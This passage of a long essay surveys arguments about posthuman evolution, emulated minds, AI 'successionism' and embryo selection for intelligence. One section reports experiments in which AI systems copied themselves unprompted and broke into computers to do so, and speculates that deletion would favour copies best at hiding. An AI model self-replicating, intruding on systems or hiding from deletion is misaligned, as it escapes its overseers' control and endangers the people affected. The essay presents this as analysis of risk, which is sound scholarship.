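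Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Animals use many of their displays to attract mates, but ems would reproduce by copying. A mind could also prove its abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect it, much as lenders now check an applicant's bank statements rather than their watch. Finally, some extravagant displays are not worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. All three points apply better to ems than to genetically enhanced people, who would still court each other and couldn't let an auditor inspect their minds directly.

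### Growing and still losing

Bostrom wants to protect what he calls "eudaemonic agents", conscious minds that spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. They might lose the resources they already had and die out, or survive indefinitely while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

Some invented numbers show how the milder kind of defeat works. Two groups start at the same size. One keeps its hobbies and grows by 9% a period, while the other does nothing but work and grows by 10%. After *n* periods, the size of the first group relative to the second is

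(1.09 ÷ 1.10)ⁿ,

which is about 0.40 after 100 periods and 0.0001 after 1,000. The hobby group is still growing all this time, and after 100 periods it is about 5,500 times its original size. Nobody has robbed it, and its members may be perfectly content. Yet it has gone from half of all minds to 29%, and after 1,000 periods it would be about one mind in 9,000.

Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the pure workers would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. How bad it seems depends on whether we care about the total amount of good in the future or only want some good lives to continue.

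The milder defeat could also turn into extinction. Growth of 9% for 1,000 periods would multiply the hobby group by more than 10³⁷, so it would probably reach some physical limit long before then. Once neither group could expand except at the other's expense, the hobby group's shrinking share would mean shrinking numbers, unless the law protected what it already owned. Bostrom doubts that a group with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth could keep it for ever. He sees one hope in a war over resources, because the two kinds of mind might not fight on opposite sides, and some eudaemonic agents could end up in the winning alliance with a permanent guarantee of safety.

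### A world order that could stop it

One remedy would be to prevent pure workers from ever arising. Ems could check each copy against the original to eliminate random errors. But minds also change as they learn, improve themselves or combine modules, and preventing all such changes might require a completely static society. Bostrom suggests a more modest safeguard, in which an em would give an unaltered copy of itself the power to reverse any change it was about to make. This could help those who wanted to keep their values, but it would do nothing about people alive now who, as ems, would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them.

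He therefore proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human interests. In the example above, a government could take half a percentage point of growth from the pure workers and give it to the hobby group. As long as the groups were the same size, both would then grow by 9.5%. Voluntary donations might not be enough, because even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would know that their own gift made almost no difference.

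But the country with this policy would grow by only 9.5% per period. A rival that let pure workers take over would grow by 10%, and after 1,000 periods the first country would be about 1% of the rival's size. It would have to abandon the policy or become insignificant. If its leaders foresaw this, they might do so early.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. He means a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level that can solve coordination problems and has no external competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code shared by nearly everyone, with its own means of enforcement. Almost any arrangement that reliably solved the problem would fit this definition, so his conclusion is less radical than it sounds. It mainly rules out leaving each country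 to protect human values by itself.

A singleton would also be dangerous, because a bad one would have no rivals to threaten it. Bostrom accepts that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. People can sometimes flee a dictatorship today, and dictators eventually die, but nobody could flee a singleton, and its rulers might be software that never aged. Even a well-meaning singleton would have to decide which minds deserved the subsidy. If it mistakenly chose minds that only seemed conscious, there would be no other country to show what it had lost. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be quite minimal and allow experiments, since it could step in later if one turned out badly. He leaves open whether anyone should be working towards one now.

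### Copies that die for one another

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) makes both the case for a singleton and the case for fearing one look stronger. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals, somewhat like ants in a colony.

Such a group would be very productive. Its members would readily serve as the short-lived copies Hanson describes, so the group could save an em in its most alert state and use a fresh copy for each short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take under an hour. The group could also run mass trials of teaching methods and software changes, since the copies in failed trials would accept deletion. Ems who feared deletion would try to escape instead. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a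 modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid such ems for the computers they needed to live.

Some people might already be willing to join. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. As he points out, that question is about a person's own future, and accepting deletion because a sibling copy will live on is a further step.

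Superorganisms might also be readier to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could completely destroy the other by attacking first but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. If total destruction counts as a loss of 100, people who each want to live would count the retaliation as a loss of 90, so attacking makes sense for them only if they are more than 90% sure that the other side would otherwise attack. A superorganism could replace its dead from backups as soon as it had new hardware. If it counted the same casualties as a loss of only 5, attacking would make sense whenever the chance of being attacked was more than 5%.

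The same copies could run a singleton. A government could save a loyal official, make billions of copies, and replace each one after a short period of work, before its loyalties could drift. It could assign one to every resident. According to Shulman, the copies could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. They could also help rivals trust each other. Two countries could set up joint inspection teams with copies loyal to each side, let them go anywhere, restrict them to short public messages, and regularly return them to their saved state so that they carried no secrets home. Many such agreements could together form a singleton.

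Exact copying would preserve the chosen ems' values, which could differ from most people's. Competition might also have changed the ems a great deal by the time a singleton formed. Shulman advises selecting and testing the first ems for benevolence, so that whatever they later built would be closer to what humans want.

### When the limits come off

Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, doubts that a singleton will work and expects humanity to vanish eventually. He begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated this many times. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220, because it no longer needed to do anything except reproduce.

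Sotala thinks human nature is similarly a product of limits. We have separate minds, can't rewrite our desires and can't copy our best workers, and within those limits it has been useful to have friends, tell stories and fall in love. Technology could remove the limits one by one. Each time, some people would be tempted to give up a part of themselves that had become unnecessary, and those who did might outcompete those who refused.

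Spiegelman's experiment is more extreme than an economy because he gave the RNA everything it needed. Minds that had to earn a living would keep whatever abilities helped them earn it, so the argument holds only if those abilities don't include the things we love. One commenter on Sotala's essay correctly objects that human development has so far gone the other way, but Bostrom's disequilibrium would explain why the trend might not continue.

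The psychiatrist Scott Alexander is more confident than Bostrom. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), he writes that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves and others "necessarily" removes whatever isn't maximally productive, including love, family and art. *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) uses the same argument against Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Alexander imagines an electric-car battery company that replaces its workers with robots and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and driverless freight trucks replace the parents who used to buy the cars. Each step raises profits. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing and even colonise space without benefiting anyone.

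Alexander sees Hanson's ems as an early stage of this process. Hanson assumes owners could make a few tweaks to an em's mind, and Alexander thinks a few would be enough. Stimulants already help people focus, and their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, would hardly matter to a mind with no body and a saved backup. Owners could keep every worker on a strong dose constantly. They could also control the part of the mind that produces pleasure. Hanson doubts that terror would get good work from ems, and he thinks owners would gain little by enslaving workers who cost only subsistence wages. But Alexander thinks a worker whose boss controlled its pleasure would be worse off than a slave, because it could never even want to do anything else.

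In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander values leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or morally important. He finds this ironic because Alexander is one of the most productive people he knows. The reply is a good answer to the claim that a life of work is worthless, since many surgeons and composers would choose one. It is a much weaker answer to Alexander's worst case, because those workers, unlike surgeons, couldn't stop caring about their work and go home.

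### Whether keeping joy would cost much

Peter McCluskey argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that people worry too much about unconscious or joyless successors. People disagree about what it is we care about, so he calls it X. In the extreme case where a mind loses X in a single step that everyone can recognise, he suspects that anyone who took that step never cared much about X. He compares the worry to the old fear that cameras steal souls, which people tend to drop once they find cameras useful. But some losses could be real and still hard to measure. For example, he thinks it possible that the change to farming made people permanently less happy.

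At the other extreme, minds lose X in millions of tiny pieces. If you could double everything else you valued by giving up a millionth of X, you would probably agree, and agree again if the offer were repeated. McCluskey admits that the incentives in this case are bad, and that it resembles Bostrom's story of the outsourcers.

McCluskey's best argument is that the instructions that make a mind capable of enjoying things are probably a tiny part of what it needs to be intelligent, so minds that keep them should grow almost as fast as minds that don't. Suppose the two groups start out equal, and minds that keep the instructions grow by 9.999% a period, rather than 9%, while minds that don't grow by 10%. The ratio of the first group to the second is still 0.99 after 1,000 periods, and takes 100,000 periods to fall to 0.40. But McCluskey warns that people tend to underestimate tiny disadvantages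 that build up over many generations.

The argument covers the ability to enjoy things but not the time spent enjoying them. Bostrom's hobbyists fall behind because they spend hours on music and friends. McCluskey would solve this by designing minds that enjoy work, which would preserve happiness but not necessarily parenting or play. He also expects the work to end once all the nearby matter has been turned into efficient computers and the probes have left for other galaxies. There would then be nothing more to gain from working, and everyone could turn to fun, unless hostile neighbours forced them to keep up their defences.

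McCluskey therefore thinks we could wait until harmful minds reached perhaps 1% of the population and then suppress them. At growth rates of 10% and 9%, they would need about 500 more periods to get from 1% to half, leaving plenty of time to react. If they doubled every period, they would need only about eight. He accepts that waiting would fail if their advantage were that large, as it might be if ems lacked X from the start. Suppressing them would also require someone able to inspect and shut down almost any software in the world. Bostrom wanted a singleton in large part to do this, but it might not be urgent if the advantage is as small as McCluskey estimates.

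### Whether AI would stay domesticated

For AI, a different reply is that people are doing the selecting. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the three basic conditions for natural selection: they differ, some spread more than others, and new versions inherit traits from old ones. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expected it to produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine?* that domesticated animals meet the same conditions. They argue that the more that agents with foresight direct evolution, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild, and that breeders can select for obedience.

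A commenter on Hanson's essay about changing values quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose test for domestication is control over reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because people decide which of them breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI easily meets this test, because companies decide which models to build and release, and they retrain chatbots that misbehave.

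In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. But they think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting, because developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals, whereas farmers don't breed cows for it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to cause trouble.

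In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely agrees, and notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Their mistakes were tolerable, however, because one vicious dog can do only limited harm.

Boudry himself says that his reply no longer holds once AI systems can reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. This would become evolution only if the copies kept making further copies, with differences that their successors inherited, faster than people deleted them. Deleting them could then make matters worse, because the survivors would be those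 best at hiding, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system is too close to evolving in this way.

Boudry thinks AI will probably escape and reproduce in this way at some point, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. He still doesn't expect a catastrophe, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But in a paper with Friederich, he calls most computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection because their copies don't vary. Their history is therefore weak evidence about software that does evolve. Boudry also admits that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, though he expects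 obedient AI to help us against AI that has escaped.

The reply never worked for free ems. An em that decides when to copy itself controls its own reproduction, as ordinary people do, so neither counts as domesticated under Boudry's test. Bostrom's outsourcers also choose whether to copy or change themselves, and nobody could domesticate them without taking away a freedom that humans have.

Domestication also protects people from disobedient minds without protecting the minds themselves. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. A company with complete control over its ems' reproduction could similarly breed the joyless workers that Bostrom describes, and they would be perfectly obedient.

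## The case that our descendants need not share our values

Some people doubt that it would matter if post-human minds lost our values. A devout English farmer of 1400 would be appalled by modern England, where most people skip church and unmarried couples live together openly. Few of us think the farmer had a right to prevent these changes. Parents may teach their children and argue with them, but hardly anyone thinks they may use force to stop their grown children from living by other values. If one generation may not force its values on the next, the same should hold over a thousand generations, however strange the last would seem to the first. On this view, emulations and AI systems are later generations of this kind.

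Europeans once burned heretics. If they had been able to fix their values permanently, we might still be doing it, and our own values may contain mistakes just as bad. The research group Forethought argues that a world in which AI locked in something close to current values would probably miss almost all the good it could have achieved. It prefers AI systems that would revise their values after careful philosophical thought, though it takes seriously the worry that they would arrive at moral truths we find alien.

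The comparison with generations is persuasive about minds that already exist, but it is less useful for deciding which minds to create. A couple who decide against having a child haven't coerced anyone, and neither has a company that trains one AI system rather than another. Parents also spend years shaping their children's values, and we would think badly of them if they didn't try. Hanson complains in Quillette that people who want AI to be "aligned" with us really want it "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He has a point about "eternally", since most people would think it wrong to give a newborn a drug that kept it in its parents' religion for life, even if they had no objection to Sunday school. This is a reason to let new minds change their values later, but it doesn't show that their starting values are unimportant.

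Each human generation also gives way to the next because people grow old and die, so the farmer's grandchildren didn't need to get rid of him. But a generation of machines might arrive while humans were still using the land.

### Who counts as a descendant

Hanson goes further and calls hostility to AI a "huge evolutionary mistake". He accepts that evolution gave us a fear of strange and powerful rivals. But he thinks that human-level AI systems will be our descendants, and that natural selection favours instincts to side with our descendants, even very different ones.

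Hanson compares AI to people who might one day live in space. He thinks it would be confused to argue that nobody should ever leave Earth because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone here. Until there are people in space, nobody is on either side of the rivalry, and the future inhabitants of both places are equally our descendants. He allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space.

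That exception matters much more for AI than for space, because any family's children might emigrate to Mars, but no family's biological children will be AI systems. If "descendants" has its ordinary meaning, Hanson's exception covers everyone in the case of AI.

Hanson's argument therefore depends on counting culture as inheritance. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that this treats two lineages as one. AI systems will inherit our memes (units of culture that people copy from each other), but they won't inherit our DNA unless somebody makes a considerable effort to preserve it. Each lineage has its own generations and can do well at the other's expense. People who protest against AI would therefore not be making an evolutionary mistake, since their genes do face a competitor. The post adds that Hanson's classification would make even the gut bacteria we excrete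 our descendants.

This is a good objection to Hanson's claim about evolution, but neither claim settles what we ought to do. A man who never donates to a sperm bank also makes a huge evolutionary mistake, and nobody thinks worse of him for it. Adoption is a better guide to the moral question. Adoptive parents pass on culture but no DNA, and they love their children as much as other parents do, so shared genes can't be essential. But they chose to become parents, and they adopted a child whose needs and feelings they already understood. Hanson would have to show that AI systems deserve the same attitude from people who never agreed to adopt them.

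### What Hanson thinks extinction would cost

In 2016 Caplan asked Hanson to score some possible futures, and Econlib published the answers. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), Hanson gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they naturally go extinct. He gave a 5 to reaching the age of ems, and a 4.9 if biological humans then went extinct a year later. Hanson added that he had written *The Age of Em* as an expert on facts and that his personal values shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of it.

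On this scoring, reaching the em stage is worth 3 points and the survival of biological humans beyond the first year is worth 0.1, a thirtieth as much. A future in which ems arrived and every human soon died would score more than twice as well as one in which humans lived out their natural span without AI. Taken literally, the scores imply that no risk to humans would justify not creating ems, as long as the ems survived.

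Caplan was appalled that Hanson could treat imminent human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew, and he couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Caplan thought human extinction would be the worst thing ever to happen, and that even an infinite population of ems wouldn't make up for it.

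Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. This answers the charge that he is indifferent to human extinction. But it doesn't change the comparison, because the gain from ems grows in proportion and is still thirty times the loss.

He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures containing many oxygen atoms can be conscious or matter morally. Much of the dispute is about consciousness. If ems feel nothing, as Caplan suspects, then creating more of them adds nothing of value. But even if ems are conscious, Hanson must also assume that new lives can make up for the deaths of existing people.

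A reader named Jared asked how terrible it would be to wake up tomorrow and find that everyone in the world now runs on a computer, with the same mind as before and a cheap robot body. His question helps to separate the two issues. Someone might answer "not very" and still think Hanson's 4.9 monstrous, because nobody in Jared's story has lost their life or their friends. Another reader, Peter Gerdes, doubted that humans could go extinct once ems existed, since ems could assemble a human genome and make synthetic eggs and sperm. But restoring the species this way wouldn't bring back anyone who had died.

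### A duty to make way for better beings

Hanson's scores are one man's judgement. *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda, 2022) sets out in detail a more systematic argument for a similar conclusion, then rejects it.

Rueda starts with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospect of a good life. The duty applies only to people who want children. Rueda then applies the principle to humanity as a whole, which meets this condition because most people want humanity to go on having descendants. If posthumans would have better lives than humans, it seems to follow that humanity should create them. Savulescu has suggested that there might be reason to create or save posthumans instead of prolonging the human line.

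Rueda calls the result the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a moral duty to direct enhancement towards "a posthuman existence that is substantially more valuable than its predecessors". No couple could do this alone, so the duty would fall on humanity collectively, like the duty to limit climate change.

The argument requires humans to disappear only when Rueda adds the impartiality of a strict utilitarian, who cares how much well-being there is and not which species enjoys it. Rueda supposes that a posthuman life contains twice as much well-being as a human one. Six billion posthumans would then have more well-being in total than ten billion humans. If Earth could support only ten billion individuals, human or posthuman, the best population would be entirely posthuman. Bringing about human extinction would then be a duty, though it need not involve killing, since the last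 humans could have posthuman children.

Utilitarians who think we should satisfy preferences can object at an earlier step in the argument that posthumans don't exist yet and so have no preferences. Rueda answers by citing the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that an older kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximise happiness, should count possible happy people's interest in coming to exist. The argument also works only if space is scarce. Parents who pick one embryo out of ten have to turn down the other nine, but a civilisation with a galaxy to settle could have both humans and posthumans for a very long time.

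Rueda's own objections begin with the transition. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, with the dangers of a divided society. A defender could reply that a mixed world is still better than one without posthumans, but Rueda points out that it would count as a failure because the principle aims at complete replacement.

Another objection is that the programme would be unfair between generations. People alive now would pay for it, partly by giving up spending on problems such as poverty, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research. The benefits would go to posthumans who might never exist, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. A utilitarian might answer that the benefits are large enough to justify the gamble. Whether they are depends heavily on what failure would be like. Suppose that humanity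 carrying on as it is would be worth 100, a posthuman future 200, and a failed attempt that left society poorer and more divided 90. With a chance of success *p*, the attempt is worth making if

200*p* + 90(1 − *p*) > 100,

which is true once *p* is above about 9%. If failure meant extinction and was worth 0, the chance would have to be above 50%. Uncertainty alone therefore won't persuade a utilitarian to give up the programme, and Rueda's complaint about fairness is more convincing to people who aren't utilitarians.

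Rueda's last objection is that we don't know what posthumans would value. Agar argues that experiences one species rightly values may be worthless to another. A chimpanzee would struggle to imagine what is good about a human life, and we may be no better placed to design a good life for posthumans. They might even be dissatisfied with the result and seek their own extinction in favour of something better.

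Anyone who says that our successors needn't share our values but should be better than us needs a standard for "better", and we can only apply standards that we hold or could come to accept. If the successors' values are too different for us to judge, we have no reason to think that replacing us with them would be an improvement. Successionists can avoid this problem by naming a few things that must survive, such as consciousness or happiness, but they would then be accepting that some human values should last.

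Rueda concludes that humans have no duty to go extinct for the sake of posthumanity, and that a full programme of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed. An unresolved difficulty is that even people who want only moderate enhancement may produce a new species in the very long run, because many small changes add up.

### Worthy successors

Similar ideas are now common in the technology world. On his podcast The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella asks guests what kind of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future after us, which he calls a "worthy successor". In The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, a 2025 interview, Hanson says a successor must be adaptive, which roughly means able to survive and spread as circumstances change. He warns that humanity is losing this ability and that, without a radical change of course, a more adaptive successor will probably replace our current world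 order. The cosmologist Martin Rees instead thinks we should step aside if our successors are conscious, according to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*.

Neither consciousness nor the ability to survive is enough alone. Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules would be highly adaptive, and conscious minds that couldn't survive would soon die out and leave the universe empty. A mind could meet both conditions and still be cruel. Rees's condition, consciousness, would also be hard to apply if Hanson is right that nobody will ever have physical proof of it.

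It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but doubts that this view is common. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that digital minds should replace us, although Musk didn't say in that sentence what should happen to humans afterwards.

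In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the usual label leaves out many people who reject replacement by AI but still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether the human race should survive. He eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

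*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of why these views might spread. The risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable eases the pain. That may be true, but it doesn't show that successionists are wrong. Hanson's psychological explanation of his opponents' views, that AI triggers an instinctive fear of outsiders, doesn't show that his opponents are wrong either.

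### Preferring one's own kind

Successionists often ask why value should require biological humans. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that such a requirement would be hard to justify, but opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She doesn't think everyone else should prefer her family to their own, but she expects most people to want their own descendants to exist, and she hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end.

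Panickssery can accept enormous changes if they happen gradually and each generation endorses the next. She doesn't object to chimp-like ancestors turning into humans, but she would object if those ancestors had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised their owners and taken over the planet. She might even accept editing herself, one gene at a time, into her own distant descendant, if she could seriously reflect on every step.

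She is less opposed to change than she first seems, and she puts a lot of weight on whether people endorse it. But Bostrom's outsourcers also endorse each step, and they end up as unconscious machinery. A series of changes can be approved at every step and still lead to an outcome that nobody at the start would have accepted, so gradual change protects the people living through it better than it protects their values.

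One commenter objects that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, which we rightly resist, so having a preference is different from endorsing it on reflection. Another participant answers that the urge to hurt people undermines our other aims, whereas we can love our own kind without giving up much else. The first commenter isn't convinced, because a world full of humans might leave no room for other happy minds. They would also want to meet a successor before accepting it, and to feel the joy of watching a child learn and play.

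Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They still think it might be useful to plan a successor that could hand down this value if humanity were about to die out anyway. Panickssery agrees that a worthy successor would be worth building if extinction were nearly inevitable, but she rejects choosing extinction for the sake of a better successor.

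### Whether replacement may be imposed

Even if replacement would be good, that wouldn't by itself justify forcing it on people who refuse. Neighbors who might raise your daughter better than you do still may not take her. Successionists who appeal to the freedom of each generation should find this especially hard to deny, since a freedom that protects children from being forced to stay the same also protects their parents from being replaced by force.

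Rueda writes that causing our own extinction for the sake of posthumans could be humanity's ultimate altruistic act. But altruism means giving up something of your own. A woman who sacrifices her neighbour's life for strangers is a murderer, though she would be a hero if she gave her own. If only some humans wanted to make way for posthumans, they would be sacrificing the rest against their will. Strict utilitarians can reject this reasoning because they hold that coercion matters only through its effects on well-being, which a large enough gain would outweigh. People who find that conclusion unacceptable have a reason to reject strict utilitarianism, whatever they think of posthumans.

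Requiring everyone to agree to every new kind of mind would be too much. You don't need your neighbours' permission to have a child whose values they will dislike, but they are entitled to a say in a project that might kill them or permanently take away their power to govern themselves. Polls suggest that the public is wary. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

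Consent is also an issue in futures where everyone survives. Teslo describes a hope common in San Francisco, called "handover", that humanity will give a benevolent AI control of its future and live on in comfort. Teslo can't see how most people would get to consent to this. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that a survey of just over 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that they don't see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

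One participant in the discussion of Panickssery's post suggests dividing up the universe. People with ordinary hopes for their friends and families would get everything within a billion light years, and enthusiasts for posthuman minds would get the rest. This might settle a quarrel over resources, but another participant points out that people also care about what happens in the other part. For example, a strict religious community might raise its children so that they could hardly ever leave the faith. However much space there was, outsiders would have to choose between leaving the community alone, which would be terrible for some of the children, and interfering, which would be terrible for most of the parents.

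The same conflict could arise over unenhanced children. A commenter on Panickssery's post thinks most people might decide, after reflection, that deliberately creating an unenhanced human is child abuse, because the child would be more likely to suffer and would have a much worse life than it could have had. Under Savulescu's principle, parents already have a moral duty to avoid this, though making that duty a law would be a large further step. Courts sometimes overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion for a sick child. If a majority came to see an ordinary human mind as a comparable harm, it could ban the birth of unenhanced children, sincerely believing that it was protecting children, and so end unenhanced humanity without killing anyone.

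## How large the gap could become, and how fast

A majority is unlikely to see having an ordinary mind as a harm if enhanced minds are only slightly better. The arguments about war and peaceful coexistence also depend on the size of the gap, and most writers who make them assume a size. Enough data now exists on several routes to enhancement to replace those assumptions with rough estimates.

### Choosing among embryos

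Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries, and a laboratory can calculate one for an embryo from a few of its cells.

Parents who choose the embryo with the highest score gain less than the score's accuracy might suggest, because the embryos are siblings. Siblings have only about half as much genetic variance among them as unrelated people do. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

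gain = E(n) × SD × √(R² ÷ 2).

E(n) is the highest value one should expect among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. SD is the standard deviation of the trait, 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains, counting only effects that hold up when researchers compare siblings. If the score explains 5%, the gain from ten embryos is

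1.54 × 15 × √0.025 ≈ 3.6 points,

and if it explains 15%, the gain is 6.3 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% | Score explains 15% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 15.4 |

Adding more embryos soon does little to increase the gain from selection. Choosing among 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calls even ten healthy embryos an optimistic number.

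Published estimates agree with the formula. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis from the website gwern.net, put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 IQ points with the best score of 2016, and at 9 points with the best score the method could produce. *The Infinitesimal* gives a lower ceiling. It assumes that a score of this type could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families, compared with 4.9% for the best score available when the paper appeared. A simulation of 100,000 families at that ceiling gave a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. For comparison, when a person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

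The start-up Herasight has since built a score that seems to pass this ceiling. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), the score has a correlation of about 0.45 with general ability within families. That is an R² of about 20%, which implies a gain of 7.3 points from choosing among ten embryos. The correlation includes a correction for measurement error in short intelligence tests. The correction is legitimate, since parents care about ability more than test results, but without it the correlation in the larger of two samples was about 0.36, which would make the gain 5.8 points. Herasight has kept part of its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score and check how well it predicts.

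Researchers disagree about how much of a score's predictive power remains when siblings are compared. A score can predict well among unrelated people partly because children with favourable genes also tend to have well-educated parents, which doesn't help a couple choose between their own embryos. Herasight found that its score kept about 88% of its association within families. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* reports that earlier scores explained up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. According to a forum's summary of that study, about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. If half of that 11% disappeared, choosing among ten embryos would yield a gain of less than 4 points.

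Companies advertise at the upper end of this range or beyond it. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel 2026) reports that a Herasight scientist promised customers up to 9 points, which would take about 20 embryos even with Herasight's own score. Nucleus Genomics ran advertisements in New York with the slogan "Have a smarter baby", but D'Agostino describes an image of its app that lists intelligence as "IQ: +2 points". Nucleus charges about $40,000 for a plan that combines IVF and screening. Its competitor Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $15,000 for a cycle of IVF, so IVF and screening for ten embryos would cost about the same. In December 2025 two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that screening of this kind was unproven and that clinics shouldn't use it yet.

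### What seven points would do

A gain of 7 points would hardly divide humanity in two. If selected children averaged 107.3 and everyone else 100, a random unselected child would still outscore a random selected one about 36% of the time. Nobody could tell the groups apart by talking to them. This fits Bostrom's prediction of overlapping continua much better than it fits the idea of masters and savages.

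The difference would be more visible among the highest scorers. Selected children would be about three and a half times as likely as others to score above 145. If one child in ten were selected, they would make up more than a quarter of the people at that level. Universities and governments that recruit from the highest scorers could therefore end up with a large share of selected people even while the averages stayed close. But high scores don't guarantee power, and people from rich families already hold far more than their share of elite jobs.

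The gains could also differ by ancestry. Marginal Revolution reports that the effect of Herasight's score among African Americans is 66% of its effect among people of European descent, which would reduce the gain from 7.3 points to about 4.8. Scores work best for populations that resemble the mostly European people whose DNA was used to train them. Better data could fix this, but until then selection would give the largest advantage to a group that is already richer on average.

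Repeating selection over generations could widen the gap further, depending on whom people marry. Roughly, a child starts with the average of its parents' genetic advantages and gains another 7.3 points from selection. If selected people always marry unselected people, the advantage in successive generations is 7.3, 11.0 and 12.8 points, and it never passes 14.6. If they marry only each other, it grows by 7.3 points each generation and reaches 73 after ten generations, or about three centuries.

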